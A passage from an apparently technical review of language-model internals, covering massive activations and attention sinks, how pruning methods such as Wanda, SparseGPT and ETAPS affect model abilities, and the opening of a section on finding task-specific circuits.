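Suppose d is 4,096 and λ is 1. A token pointing in an unrelated direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with s, so the output is about 1. A token with a cosine of 0.5 produces 1,024. A second channel with the same s but a λ of 0.5 produces 512 for the same token. The real channels share nearly the same s, which explains why they reach large values together and stay in nearly the same ratio to one another.

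The large λ comes from unusually large entries in the down projection, combined with gate and up rows that point in almost the same direction. This would explain why a single super weight can matter so much, since if one entry W_down(k, i) dominates the sum, setting it to zero removes most of the massive activation.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a case study of Qwen3-4B, where the jump happens in layer 7. They also found that the rescaling step just before the feed-forward block contributes. That step multiplies each channel by a learned factor, which Sun and colleagues absorb into the weight matrices to simplify their formulas. In layer 7, much of the first token's size is in channels with large factors, so the step enlarges it far more than other tokens. The feed-forward block then does most of the amplifying.

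### Why it happens to the first token

The amplifier affects only tokens that align with s, and the first token nearly always does. Sun and colleagues tested each item in a model's vocabulary as the first token and counted how many developed massive activations. In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 items did, and the share was above 98% in all seven models they tested. The same items rarely developed massive activations in later positions.

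This happens because the first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention weight on itself is always 1. For this token, the attention block reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix, and after training this matrix moves almost any vector towards s. Full stops and line breaks can also move towards s because some early heads make them attend mostly to themselves. The few exceptions among first tokens are mainly rare characters whose vectors barely changed during training.

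### From an enormous value to a fixed vector

The next block begins by rescaling the token's vector to length √d, which is 64 for a vector with 4,096 channels. Suppose two channels hold 1,024 and 512, and the other 4,094 each hold 1 or −1. The vector's length is about 1,147, so rescaling multiplies every entry by about 0.056. The two large entries become 57.2 and 28.6, and the others become 0.056 or −0.056.

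Another token, with a cosine of 0.4 to s, would have 655 and 328 in those channels before rescaling, and 57.0 and 28.5 after it, with 0.087 elsewhere. Rescaling removes nearly everything that distinguished the two tokens. Even if they differ in all the other channels, their rescaled vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Sun and colleagues measured similarities close to 1 between real tokens of this kind in Llama-2-7B. Shi and colleagues found that the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B is nearly the same whatever the input.

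Attention heads compute a key from this vector, so the key is nearly constant too. In some heads, the queries of other tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to ordinary keys, so the token, called an attention sink, receives a large share of attention on almost every input. The sink is useful because a head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) confirms earlier reports that sink tokens usually have very small value vectors. When a head puts most of a token's attention on the sink, it therefore adds little to that token's residual stream and is in effect switched off for that token.

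### Training models without them

These findings all describe finished models, which may depend on something they could have been trained without. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained a series of seven-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one feature of the design at a time. They report a budget of 100 billion tokens per model, but the 5,000 steps of two million tokens they list add up to only 10 billion. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave, on average, more than 30% of its attention to some token in the first half of a 64-token text.

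| Design | Perplexity on C4 | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function of each entry instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
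| The same gate, but with values that ignore the input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changing the normalisation shrinks or removes the massive activations but leaves the attention sinks in place. An extra normalisation step limits how much a block can add to the residual stream. A bounded function applied to each entry separately prevents one enormous entry from shrinking the others, so the model can no longer produce a constant vector in the usual way. The models still use the first token as a sink, so they must mark it in some other way.

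A gate removes both phenomena. It multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token, so the head can switch off directly and doesn't need a sink. If the gate's values are the same for every input, the head can't switch off this way, and both phenomena return.

In the last row, sinks become much rarer while the largest activation grows tenfold. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help a model predict from nearby words, by drawing attention away from distant ones. That may be right, but they measured sinks on 64-token texts in every model, and this model was never trained to predict anything in the first 1,024 positions. It may well have more sinks on the long texts it was trained for.

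Language-modelling performance hardly changes across these rows. The paper reports one result for each design and no measure of variation between runs, so the improvement from 10.1 to 9.8 may be chance. But the results show no sign that a model performs worse without massive activations.

Squaring is an efficient way to produce a massive activation, but transformers in the same series also produced them without it, so the amplifier explanation doesn't cover every case. Replacing SwiGLU with GeLU, an older feed-forward design, gave a largest activation of 3,369, close to the standard model's. The largest activation was 688 in a model with a single linear layer in place of each feed-forward block, and 637 in a model with only attention blocks. Neither of these last two models has a feed-forward block that can amplify a value sharply in one step, and their large values built up over many layers.

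Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, tested the gate on other models. In a public pair of one-billion-parameter Qwen models, the largest single value they observed was 17,536 without the gate, on the first token, and 378 with it. They also trained two 410-million-parameter models on 15 billion tokens, making the gated model's feed-forward blocks smaller to offset the gate's extra weights. The largest activation, averaged over layers, was 320 without the gate and 67 with it. The gated model also had slightly better perplexity on WikiText, at 27.99 compared with 29.53.

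### Why training makes the values so large

Once a massive activation dominates its token's vector, quadrupling the activation has almost no further effect on the next block because of the rescaling, so it is puzzling that training produces values in the thousands. Chen and colleagues look for the reason in the gradients, which measure how a small change in each activation would change the model's error. Training computes gradients from the last layer back to the first and uses them to adjust the weights.

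Attention weights determine how gradients flow back as well as how values flow forward. For one head, the gradient that reaches the value vector of token s is

gradient(v_s) = Σ_t a(t, s) × g_t

where a(t, s) is the attention that a token t gives to s, and g_t is the gradient at the head's output for t. If 1,000 later tokens each give the first token half their attention, and their gradients point the same way, the first token receives 500 times the gradient of one of them. Chen and colleagues call this a gradient sink. In the models they measured, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

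Massive activations reduce this concentrated gradient before it passes into earlier layers. On the way back through the rescaling step, a gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the vector that the step rescaled:

gradient before the step ≤ largest scale factor × gradient after the step / rms(x)

Here rms(x), the root mean square, is the length of the vector x divided by √d. It is about 18 for the token with 1,024 and 512 in two channels, and 1 for a token without them. The massive activations therefore lower the upper bound on the gradient by a factor of about 18. On this account, they grow because they limit the gradient from the sink.

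If so, massive activations should become unnecessary when that gradient is reduced in another way. Chen and colleagues tested this with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector v by |v|² / (|v|² + C), where C is a learned constant. A vector with |v|² = 9C keeps 90% of its length, and one with |v|² = C/9 keeps 10%. Because sink tokens have small value vectors, V-scale reduces the gradient on them in particular. In models with 0.3 billion parameters, it cut the first token's typical gradient from 40.3 times the average to 5.6 times. The massive activations shrank substantially, but the attention sinks remained.

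V-scale also changes the values that the model uses to make predictions, and that change could have caused the result. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a control model with altered gradients but the same forward formula. Its massive activations shrank similarly. This is good evidence that gradients contribute to the activations' growth, although the control was a single small model.

As in the other designs, suppressing massive activations had little effect on language modelling. For one-billion-parameter models, WikiText perplexity was 22.83 with V-scale and 22.84 without it. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, perplexity was slightly worse with V-scale, at 15.91 against 15.27. But when the researchers rounded activations to eight bits on one fixed scale, the V-scale model kept much of its ability to find a fact in a long text, while the standard model's ability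 fell to nearly zero.

The gradient account and the amplifier account are compatible, since the first explains why training favours large values and the second explains how the network produces them. Kim and colleagues also found that the gate reduced the gradient on the first token's value vector from 25.4 to 5.7 times the average, which fits the gradient account. The model with rarer sinks and activations of 38,470 is harder to explain this way, because fewer sinks should mean less gradient to control. This difficulty disappears if the model does have sinks on longer texts.

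### How they develop during training

Which channels end up with massive activations depends on chance. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices, and found no overlap between the versions' three largest channels. Within a run, the largest channels are established early. In one version, the three channels that were largest at the end of training were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

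The size of massive activations depends partly on weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In a 51-million-parameter model, McClendon and colleagues found that the peak size of the largest activation fell roughly with the square root of the decay strength, so four times as much decay would halve the peak. With no decay, the activation did not peak during the run. Sun and colleagues saw the same effect in larger models. Turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and slightly worsened perplexity, from 10.1 to 10.4. The size of a massive activation is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps the model.

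Training also concentrates the sink in fewer channels. In Pythia-410M, the top three channels made up 55% of the squared length of the sink token's vector at step 16,000, and 99% at the end of training. These channels partly compensate for one another. At step 16,000, switching off any one of them lowered attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015, but switching off all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

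The reduction in gradient depends on the whole vector. When McClendon and colleagues switched off large channels one at a time in the 51-million-parameter model, the gradient multiplied by the root mean square stayed nearly constant, as the formula predicts. The largest channel accounted for only about 5% of the root mean square, so it had no special role. But that model was small and briefly trained, with many channels of similar size. In a model where three channels make up 99% of the squared length, removing those three would remove nearly all of the effect.

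The paper suggests that zeroing individual channels may not remove the sink, because it would form again in other channels. It cites a comparison of random seeds as confirmation, but this shows only that the channels differ between runs. In the small model, the largest channel did grow back after it was suppressed and training resumed. A finished model cannot recover this way without further training.

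### Are the critical units the same channels?

The evidence that Qin's critical units produce massive activations is indirect but fairly strong. Most of the units are outputs of down projections in the first and last layers, where massive activations enter and leave the residual stream. The counts are also similar, since Sun and colleagues point to three channels with massive activations in Llama-3-8B and Qin and colleagues found five critical units in the instruction-tuned version. The critical units stay the same when the text changes and when the model is trained further, as one would expect of channels that settle early in pretraining. The top channels in Pythia-410M also compensate for one another, which resembles the behavior of the Llama-3.2 models, which collapsed only after losing all four critical units.

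Rescaling could also explain why halving the critical units did little harm while zeroing them was disastrous. In the example, halving 1,024 and 512 gives 512 and 256, which become 56.9 and 28.4 after rescaling, almost the same as without halving. Setting them to zero removes the fixed vector and makes the other channels 18 times larger. The example is too simple to explain why the real model broke when the units were cut to 30%, since by the same arithmetic that cut would also have little effect.

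Two of Qin's results count against the idea. First, zeroing up to 1,000 of the most active units did only modest damage, even though ranking units by size should find massive activations immediately. Averaging over the 30 tokens of the test passage would not hide them, because a value of 1,024 on one token still adds 34 to the average. Second, reversing the sign of the critical units did far less damage than zeroing them. If these units produce the sink's fixed vector, reversing their sign should reverse the sink's key, so heads that normally attend to the sink would avoid it. These models may depend more on the size of the value than on its sign, but that is a guess.

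The precision test that Qin and colleagues cite against "scale outliers" is not relevant here, because the amplifier depends only on multiplication and addition and would produce nearly the same large values at every precision they tried. Publishing the critical units' activations, or comparing their positions with those of the known massive activations, would settle the question.

Ji's keystone neurons are less likely to be massive activations. Even the smallest set has 22 units, while massive activations appear in only a few channels, and removing keystone neurons usually raises perplexity much less than removing Qin's units. Ji and colleagues' patching test also seems to support this distinction. Mean ablation of massive activations left LLaMA2-7B working normally, but mean ablation of keystone neurons reduced accuracy to zero, which suggests that the keystone neurons' values vary with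 the input and that this variation matters.

That inference depends on how Ji and colleagues calculated the mean. Suppose a channel always holds 1,000 on the first of 100 tokens and zero on the rest, so its mean over all tokens is 10. Replacing every value with 10 would nearly erase the massive activation and add a false signal to the other 99 tokens, so the model could fail even though the channel never varies with the input. Using a separate mean for each position would avoid this problem. Ji's sets may also mix a few such channels with many ordinary units that are active on every task. Repeating the test after leaving those channels out of the set would show whether the other units matter by themselves.

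### A constant that other parts depend on

Massive activations cannot store much of a model's knowledge. A value that is nearly the same for every input carries almost no information about that input, so it cannot distinguish a question about France from one about Italy. But the later layers were trained with this value present in the first token. Without it, many heads lose the key that lets them switch off and receive vectors unlike those they were trained on. The model can then fail completely even if the weights that store its knowledge are intact.

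An experiment by Kim and colleagues supports this. At each layer of the two Qwen models, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict the next token from the model's internal state. In the middle and later layers of the ungated model, the classifiers at first did worse than assigning equal probability to every token. Once the researchers had put all channels on the same scale and trained the classifiers for longer, they did about equally well on both models. The ungated model had as much information about the next token as the gated one, but the massive activations had made it harder to extract.

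Slightly weakening the fixed vector can improve accuracy. Shi and colleagues masked some of the channels with large scale factors at the input to attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. Without further training, accuracy on MMLU rose from 53.8% to 54.3%. The gain is small, but it shows that a trained model can tolerate some change to this vector, even though completely removing a massive activation can stop the model from working.

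Training without massive activations may make models harder to break, but the retraining experiments measured perplexity and activation size, not resistance to damage. A gated model could still depend on a few units of some other kind. Running Qin's search on both of the public Qwen models would test this directly.

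## Deleting most of a trained network and measuring what is lost

Many models need their massive activations, but a value that never changes is not enough to produce answers. To find out how much of a network is enough, researchers delete a large part of it and test what remains. Engineers have long used this method, called pruning, to make networks smaller and faster. Around 1990, *Optimal Brain Damage*, by Le Cun, Denker and Solla, reported that a network for recognising handwritten digits performed almost as well after 60% of its 2,578 weights were deleted and the rest retrained. Current language models have millions of times as many weights, and the result of pruning them depends heavily on which weights are removed.

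### Choosing what to delete

The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. It ignores what each weight multiplies. Le Cun and colleagues instead estimate how much the network's error would rise without the weight. In a fully trained network the error is at a minimum, so moving a weight in either direction raises it. How fast it rises depends on the curvature h, which measures how sharply the error bends upwards as the weight moves. Setting a weight w to zero moves it by its full value, so the estimated damage is

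rise in error ≈ ½ · h · w²

Suppose one weight is 0.5 and has a curvature of 0.2, while another is 0.1 and has a curvature of 10. Deleting the first increases the network's loss by 0.025, and deleting the second increases it by 0.05. Magnitude pruning would delete the second weight first because it is smaller, although deleting it does twice as much harm.

The estimate assumes that training has finished, that the error follows a parabola all the way to w = 0, and that the damage from several deletions is the sum of the damage from each. In the digit network, the prediction was accurate for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that, the real error rose faster than predicted, partly because weights interact. If two weights of 1 multiply the same input x, deleting either one changes the output by x, giving a squared error of x². Deleting both changes it by 2x, giving a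 squared error of 4x², which is twice the sum of the separate errors. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced the Optimal Brain Surgeon method, criticises the earlier method for ignoring such interactions. But a full account needs a number for every pair of weights, which is about 6.5 million numbers for the digit network and more than 10¹⁹ for a model with eight billion weights.

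Current methods for language models make the problem manageable by treating each weight matrix separately. They run a small sample of text, the calibration set, through the model and estimate how much each deletion would change the matrix's output. Deleting a weight w that multiplies an input x changes the output by w · x on each token, so the total squared change is w² · Σx². Wanda, the method that *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced, ranks weights by the square root of this:

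score = |w| × ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is √Σx², the size of the input over the calibration set. The formula is equivalent to Optimal Brain Damage applied to one matrix at a time. The curvature of the squared change is 2Σx², and half of that times w² gives the same total, w²Σx². For each output of the matrix, Wanda deletes the lowest-scoring weights and leaves the others unchanged.

SparseGPT, a slightly older method, also adjusts the surviving weights to compensate. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, give its score for a weight on input j as

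score = w² / [(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

where X contains the inputs over the calibration set and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If the inputs are unrelated and λ is zero, this is the square of Wanda's score. If another input carries much the same information, the score is lower, because adjusting the other weight can make up for most of the loss. For two inputs of equal size with a correlation of 0.9, the cost of deleting one weight falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19% of what it would be without the adjustment.

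*Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) explains that input size matters in language models because some channels have consistently large activations. A weight of 0.01 on an input of 1,000 contributes as much as a weight of 10 on an input of 1, but magnitude pruning would delete the smaller weight early. Chrysostomou and colleagues removed half the weights from several models, using both magnitude pruning and Wanda, which also accounts for input size. Perplexity in OPT-IML 1.3B rose from 14.7 to 1,391 with magnitude pruning but only to 17.9 with Wanda. In Llama-2-7B, it rose from 6.5 to 19.1 with magnitude pruning and to 7.9 with Wanda.

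In Mistral-7B, however, magnitude pruning raised perplexity only from 6.3 to 8.0. Subramanian and colleagues ruined this same model by deleting a single weight, so magnitude pruning must have kept that weight while deleting billions of others. A model that can be ruined by one deletion can therefore tolerate billions of others if the pruning method keeps the few weights on which the rest depend.

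### Scattered weights and whole units

The methods above delete scattered weights, which leaves matrices of the same shape with zeros in them. Structured pruning removes whole units, attention heads or layers. It usually loses more accuracy because it deletes important weights along with unimportant ones. Suppose two units have two weights each, and in both units deleting one weight lowers accuracy by 9 points and deleting the other lowers it by 1. Deleting the less important weight from each unit removes half the weights and loses 2 points, but deleting one whole unit loses 10. A compromise called 2:4 sparsity removes exactly two of every four neighbouring weights, even where three of the four matter.

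In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these options on Llama-3.1-8B. Each method removed half of the weights it was allowed to prune, and the table gives the results before any retraining. Accuracy is the average over eight tests of common sense, science and reading, where random guessing would score about 34%.

| What the method removes | Method | WikiText-2 perplexity | Average accuracy |
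|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 5.8 | 74.0% |
| Scattered weights | SparseGPT | 8.8 | 67.5% |
| Scattered weights | Wanda | 9.3 | 67.0% |
| Two of every four weights | SparseGPT | 15.0 | 59.4% |
| Residual and feed-forward channels, chosen by training | Sheared LLaMA | 13.3 | 59.2% |
| Attention heads and feed-forward units | FLAP | 34.2 | 42.3% |
| Residual and feed-forward channels, chosen by activation size | Minitron-width | 182 | 37.9% |
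| 16 of the 32 layers | Minitron-depth | 600 | 35.4% |

The model kept about 84% of its margin over guessing after losing half its weights, scattered across the network, but almost none after losing half its layers. Sheared LLaMA did much better than the other structured methods because it uses training to find what to remove, so part of the damage in the other rows comes from removing the wrong parts.

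Scattered pruning is weak evidence that a few units are sufficient, because it usually leaves all the units in place. The half-sparse Llama model still has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward units each, though each unit has lost some of its connections. Only structured pruning, which removes whole units, directly tests whether fewer units are enough, and under it the model fails after much less has been removed.

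Some whole parts can still be removed with little loss of accuracy. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed the attention heads that attend most to the first token, which acts as an attention sink. In Gemma-3-4B, at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy fell only from 64.8% to 64.1%. Choosing parts by the size of their weights reduced it to 54.3%. This is consistent with the importance of massive activations, because heads that mostly attend to the sink are already nearly switched off.

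The choice of what to remove also affects speed. Xu and colleagues found that on Google's TPU chips, setting half the weights to zero, either scattered or in a 2:4 pattern, did not make training steps faster, because the chips still multiplied by the zeros. Removing half the layers made each step 1.9 times as fast. Some graphics processors can run faster with the 2:4 pattern, and special software can speed up models with scattered zeros when there are enough of them.

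### How far pruning can go

Early work on pretrained transformers suggested that a large share of their weights could be removed with little loss in performance. In *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023) deleted the smallest weights in one step, fine-tuned the remaining ones on a task, and looked for the point where performance began to drop sharply. They called this point "essential sparsity" and defined it as the level at which removing slightly more weights would leave performance more than 1% below the full model's. Across several language and vision models, they could remove about 30% to 50% of the weights before reaching it.

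The threshold depended on the task and the model. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, performance dropped sharply at about 60% sparsity for BERT-base but at 40% for OPT-1.3B, a model about ten times larger. The researchers fine-tuned most of the models after pruning, so these thresholds reflect performance after fine-tuning had repaired what damage it could. They also deleted weights from Vicuna-7B without fine-tuning and reported a similar pattern on MMLU.

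The definition alone does not show a natural breaking point, because any steadily declining curve will cross a 1% line somewhere. Perplexity often worsens gradually at first. *AutoAssumption* (2026) lists perplexities for LLaMA-7B pruned with Wanda: 5.70 at 10% sparsity, 5.82 at 20%, 6.00 at 30% and 6.39 at 40%. Each additional tenth of the weights removed raises perplexity by more than the one before. At 50% sparsity, accuracy had not collapsed, but its average over seven tests was 55.2%, compared with 60.4% for the full model.

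Newer models seem to lose more when pruned. According to *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025), removing half the weights with Wanda raised LLaMA-2-13B's perplexity from 4.57 to 5.54 (21%) and LLaMA-3-8B's from 5.83 to 8.96 (54%). With the 2:4 pattern, LLaMA-3-8B's perplexity rose to 21.58. Adjusting the remaining weights so that each part of the pruned model reproduced the original's outputs more closely lowered this to between about 10 and 13.

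One explanation is that longer training makes use of more of the weights. Xu and colleagues' results allow a partial test of this. They pruned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and a model of the same design that they had trained on 200 billion tokens, far fewer than Meta used. After SparseGPT removed half the weights, average accuracy fell by 6.5 percentage points in Meta's model and by 3.2 in their own. With Wanda, the losses were 7.0 and 4.3 points. The perplexity results are mixed, however. Wanda raised perplexity by 60% in Meta's model and by 67% in their own. The two models also learned from different text, so the amount of training may not be the only cause.

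Larger models tolerate pruning better on some measures but not on others. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), removing 20% of the model by structured pruning lowered average accuracy from 72.1% to 71.1% for Qwen3-32B and from 65.4% to 63.0% for Qwen3-4B. With 50% removed, Qwen3-32B still scored 66.5%. But in Chrysostomou and colleagues' results, removing half the weights with Wanda raised perplexity by 21% to 22% in all three sizes of Llama-2, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

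### Removing 90% or more

When researchers delete more than about 60% of the weights, the result depends mainly on whether they adjust the surviving weights on real text. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ETAPS, which removes weights in 32 stages. At each stage, it scores every remaining weight by its size times its average absolute gradient. This score approximates how much the model's error responds to that weight. ETAPS deletes the lowest-scoring weights, then trains a small selection of the survivors before the next stage. The whole process uses about 67 million tokens. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2-7B.

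| Sparsity | Wanda, perplexity | SparseGPT, perplexity | ETAPS, perplexity | ETAPS, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.47 | 5.47 | 5.47 | 60.2% |
| 70% | 77.1 | 27.8 | 11.0 | 49.2% |
| 80% | 2,226 | 119 | 14.2 | 44.5% |
| 90% | 6,477 | 1,369 | 21.0 | 38.8% |

At 50% sparsity, ETAPS gave similar perplexities whether it removed the weights gradually (6.66) or all at once (6.54). At 90%, gradual removal gave 21.0 and one-step removal gave 34.2. When no weights were trained between the stages, perplexity reached 463. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance, but the differences at 90% are large.

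The model is much less accurate with a tenth of its weights than its perplexity of 21 might suggest. A model ruined by magnitude pruning, with a perplexity of 48,000, still scored 32.8% on the same seven tests, presumably by guessing. The ETAPS model kept about 60% of the original's advantage over that score at 70% sparsity, but only 22% at 90%. Randrianantenaina and colleagues also tested 99% sparsity, where perplexity was 46.1, but they did not report accuracy there.

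The largest model they pruned, LLaMA-2-70B, had a perplexity of 11.7 after losing 90% of its weights. It then had about seven billion left, roughly as many as the intact LLaMA-2-7B, whose perplexity is 5.5. Chrysostomou and colleagues found a smaller gap at lower sparsity. Llama-2-13B with half its weights had a perplexity of 6.9, compared with 6.5 for the complete 7B model. In both cases, the pruned network performed worse than a network trained from the start with about the same number of weights.

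When a pruned network fails at a given sparsity, another pruning method may still succeed with the same number of weights. At 90% sparsity, Wanda's selection gave a perplexity of 6,477, while ETAPS kept just as many weights and reached 21. Pruning can therefore show that a certain number of weights is enough, but not that it is the smallest possible number.

Retraining complicates the test further. The pruned network can relearn what it lost, so a high score after retraining does not show that the remaining part was sufficient before it. Xu and colleagues removed half of their own 8-billion-parameter model by deleting channels. Its perplexity rose from 9.0 to 36,762, and its accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the level of guessing. Training it on 50 billion more tokens brought perplexity back to 9.0 and accuracy to 66.3%, close to the original's 68.6%.

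A comparison by Xu and colleagues is further evidence that a model can lose its function without losing everything it learned. They trained a network of the same shape on the same 50 billion tokens, but starting from random weights. It did worse than the pruned network, reaching a perplexity of 11.2 and an accuracy of 59.9%. The pruned network's advantage must have come from the weights it inherited, even though they could not produce coherent predictions at first.

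Even the most successful pruning leaves far more than a few units. At 50% sparsity, Llama-3.1-8B still has 4.5 billion of its 8 billion weights, which is more than half because the methods don't prune some parts, such as the table that turns tokens into vectors. The five critical units in Llama-3-8B-Instruct involve 71,680 weights, and the pruned Llama-3.1-8B has over 60,000 times as many. At 90% sparsity, LLaMA-2-7B still has more than 600 million weights but has lost most of its measured ability. Much smaller parts of a network, called circuits, can sometimes perform a single task, but the pruning experiments test whether the remaining network can still do everything the original could.

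### Losses that averages hide

Some abilities decline much more than the average. Xu and colleagues report separate scores on each test for Llama-3.1-8B after SparseGPT removed half its weights. The last column gives the share of its original margin over guessing that the model kept.

| Test | Before | After | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 74.3% | 72.5% | 93% |
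| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a given passage) | 82.0% | 79.2% | 91% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 81.1% | 67.4% | 76% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 53.4% | 43.0% | 63% |

The two science tests require knowledge that the question doesn't supply, while the answers in BoolQ are in the passage. OpenBookQA, another science test, fits this pattern less well, because the model kept 87% of its margin there. But the model's score fell by only 2.6 points, which is close to the standard error of 2.2 points.

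Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, compared how pruning affects a model's ability to answer questions from memory and its ability to answer them from evidence in the prompt. They used SparseGPT to prune two OPT and two LLaMA models with between 13 and 33 billion parameters, and found the largest share of weights they could remove while keeping average accuracy within 5% of the full model's. When the models had to answer from memory, the limit was 30% on one dataset and 40% on another. When the prompt included the relevant evidence, the limits rose to 50% and 60%.

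A model given evidence in the prompt may still answer from memory, so Jin and colleagues also gave the models passages with made-up answers that contradicted the facts, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the passage. The models could lose up to 70% of their weights before performance on this test suffered. The limit was 60% on another test, where the prompt gave examples of inputs and outputs from a simple mathematical rule and the models had to apply the rule to a new input. The ability to use information in the prompt, known as in-context learning, therefore survived much heavier pruning than the recall of facts.

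The pruning score could cause part of this difference. Wanda and SparseGPT measure input size over a calibration set, in which any one fact is rarely relevant. Suppose one input is 10 on a single token out of 1,000 and zero otherwise, while another is always 1. Wanda measures their sizes as 10 and about 32. If both have equal weights, Wanda deletes the weight on the rare input first, even though deleting it changes the output on that token ten times as much as deleting the other would.

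This cannot be the whole explanation, because Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared unpruned models of different sizes. Smaller models were much worse at recalling facts but almost as good at using the prompt. A simpler explanation is that each fact takes up storage, while one method of copying an answer from a passage works for many passages.

Perplexity can hide much of this kind of loss. Sok and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B by 25% with a structured version of Wanda. Its perplexity rose only from 7.7 to 10.8, but its MMLU score fell from 65.3% to 34.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Their own method, which removes heads that mostly attend to the first token, gave a much worse perplexity of 20.6 but a higher MMLU score of 52.4%. They chose these heads by measuring attention on MMLU questions, which may have helped on that test, but their method also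 averaged higher across all eight tests, with 63.1% against 57.2%.

A pruned classifier can also nearly match the original's overall accuracy while failing much more often on rare kinds of examples. If a category makes up 1% of a test and accuracy on it falls from 80% to 40%, the overall score drops by only 0.4 points. Jin and colleagues cite work on image classifiers by Hooker and others, who found that pruning may do particular harm to categories with few examples.

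### Corrupted, unfamiliar and hostile inputs

Liebenwein and others (2021), cited by Jin and colleagues, found that pruned networks were less accurate than full ones on inputs unlike their training data. A method that selects weights by their effect on familiar data can remove those that matter only for unfamiliar data, so an ordinary test may not reveal the harm.

Other studies found improvements. Jin and others (2022) found that pruning reduced the harm from mislabelled training examples. Chrysostomou and colleagues cite work by Hasan and others (2024), which suggests that pruning can make language models more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Chrysostomou and colleagues also tested five language models on summarising news articles, legal contracts and medical research. The pruned models' summaries contained fewer claims that the source did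 not support, and the risk of such claims fell further as sparsity increased.

That result is consistent with the loss of factual recall. A summary should contain only what is in the document, so a model that recalls fewer facts of its own has less to add by mistake. Chrysostomou and colleagues found that the pruned models' summaries shared more words with the source, which suggests that the models relied on it more. Some of their automatic measures also favour copying, because they check whether the document supports each sentence of the summary, and it fully supports a copied sentence. The summaries did not always improve overall. On one set of news articles, pruning with SparseGPT lowered Llama-2-7B's score for word overlap with human summaries from 38.9 to 34.0.

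One study found a loss and the other an improvement, although both used SparseGPT and Wanda without retraining and at overlapping sparsity levels. Their tasks differed: one required facts from the model's memory, while the other penalised facts that were not in the prompt. The improvement may not continue at higher sparsity. Chrysostomou and colleagues stopped at 50% because language models break down soon after that, and a model that cannot write coherently will not produce reliable summaries.

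Retraining matters more for wrong labels, because they can only do harm while a network is learning. A pruned network has fewer weights to memorise individual exceptions, which include both mislabelled pictures and correctly labelled pictures of unusual things. Pruning could therefore protect a network from bad data but make it worse on rare cases, and overall accuracy would rise or fall depending on which kind of exception was more common.

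Resistance to jailbreaks is harder to interpret, since a model may give fewer harmful answers simply because it has become less capable. The resistance of a lightly pruned model also may not hold for one that has lost 90% of its weights and then been trained further. Randrianantenaina and colleagues evaluated their heavily pruned models with perplexity and multiple-choice tests, and they acknowledge that these tests do not fully capture whether pruning preserves safety.

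## Finding the smallest part that performs one task

A single ability, such as choosing between "is" and "are", should need much less of a network than all its abilities together. Researchers have found single-task circuits that use well under 1% of a model's neurons or of the weights in its layers.

### Isolating and testing a circuit

The researcher starts with a task that has a clear right answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and after "The parent" it should do the opposite. The score is the difference between the two verbs' logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities.

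The next step is to find the parts that matter. One method, attribution, estimates each neuron's effect from two versions of the sentence:

estimated effect = change in activation × gradient of the score

If a neuron's activation is 2 higher after "The parents", and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the score, the neuron's estimated effect on the score is 0.6. The researcher keeps the neurons with the largest estimated effects. This method is fast because it estimates the effects of all neurons at once, but it ignores interactions between them.

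The other method learns a mask. Each weight w gets an extra number m, and the network uses w × σ(m/T) in place of w, where σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the m values, rewarding good performance on the task and penalising every weight kept. T shrinks during training, which pushes each factor σ(m/T) towards 0 or 1. As T falls from 1 to 0.1, the factor rises from 0.62 to 0.99 for m = 0.5 and drops from 0.38 to 0.01 for m = −0.5.

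The researcher then removes everything outside the circuit and measures the score, and afterwards restores the network and removes only the circuit. Arora and colleagues put both results on a common scale:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything removed) / (full model − everything removed)

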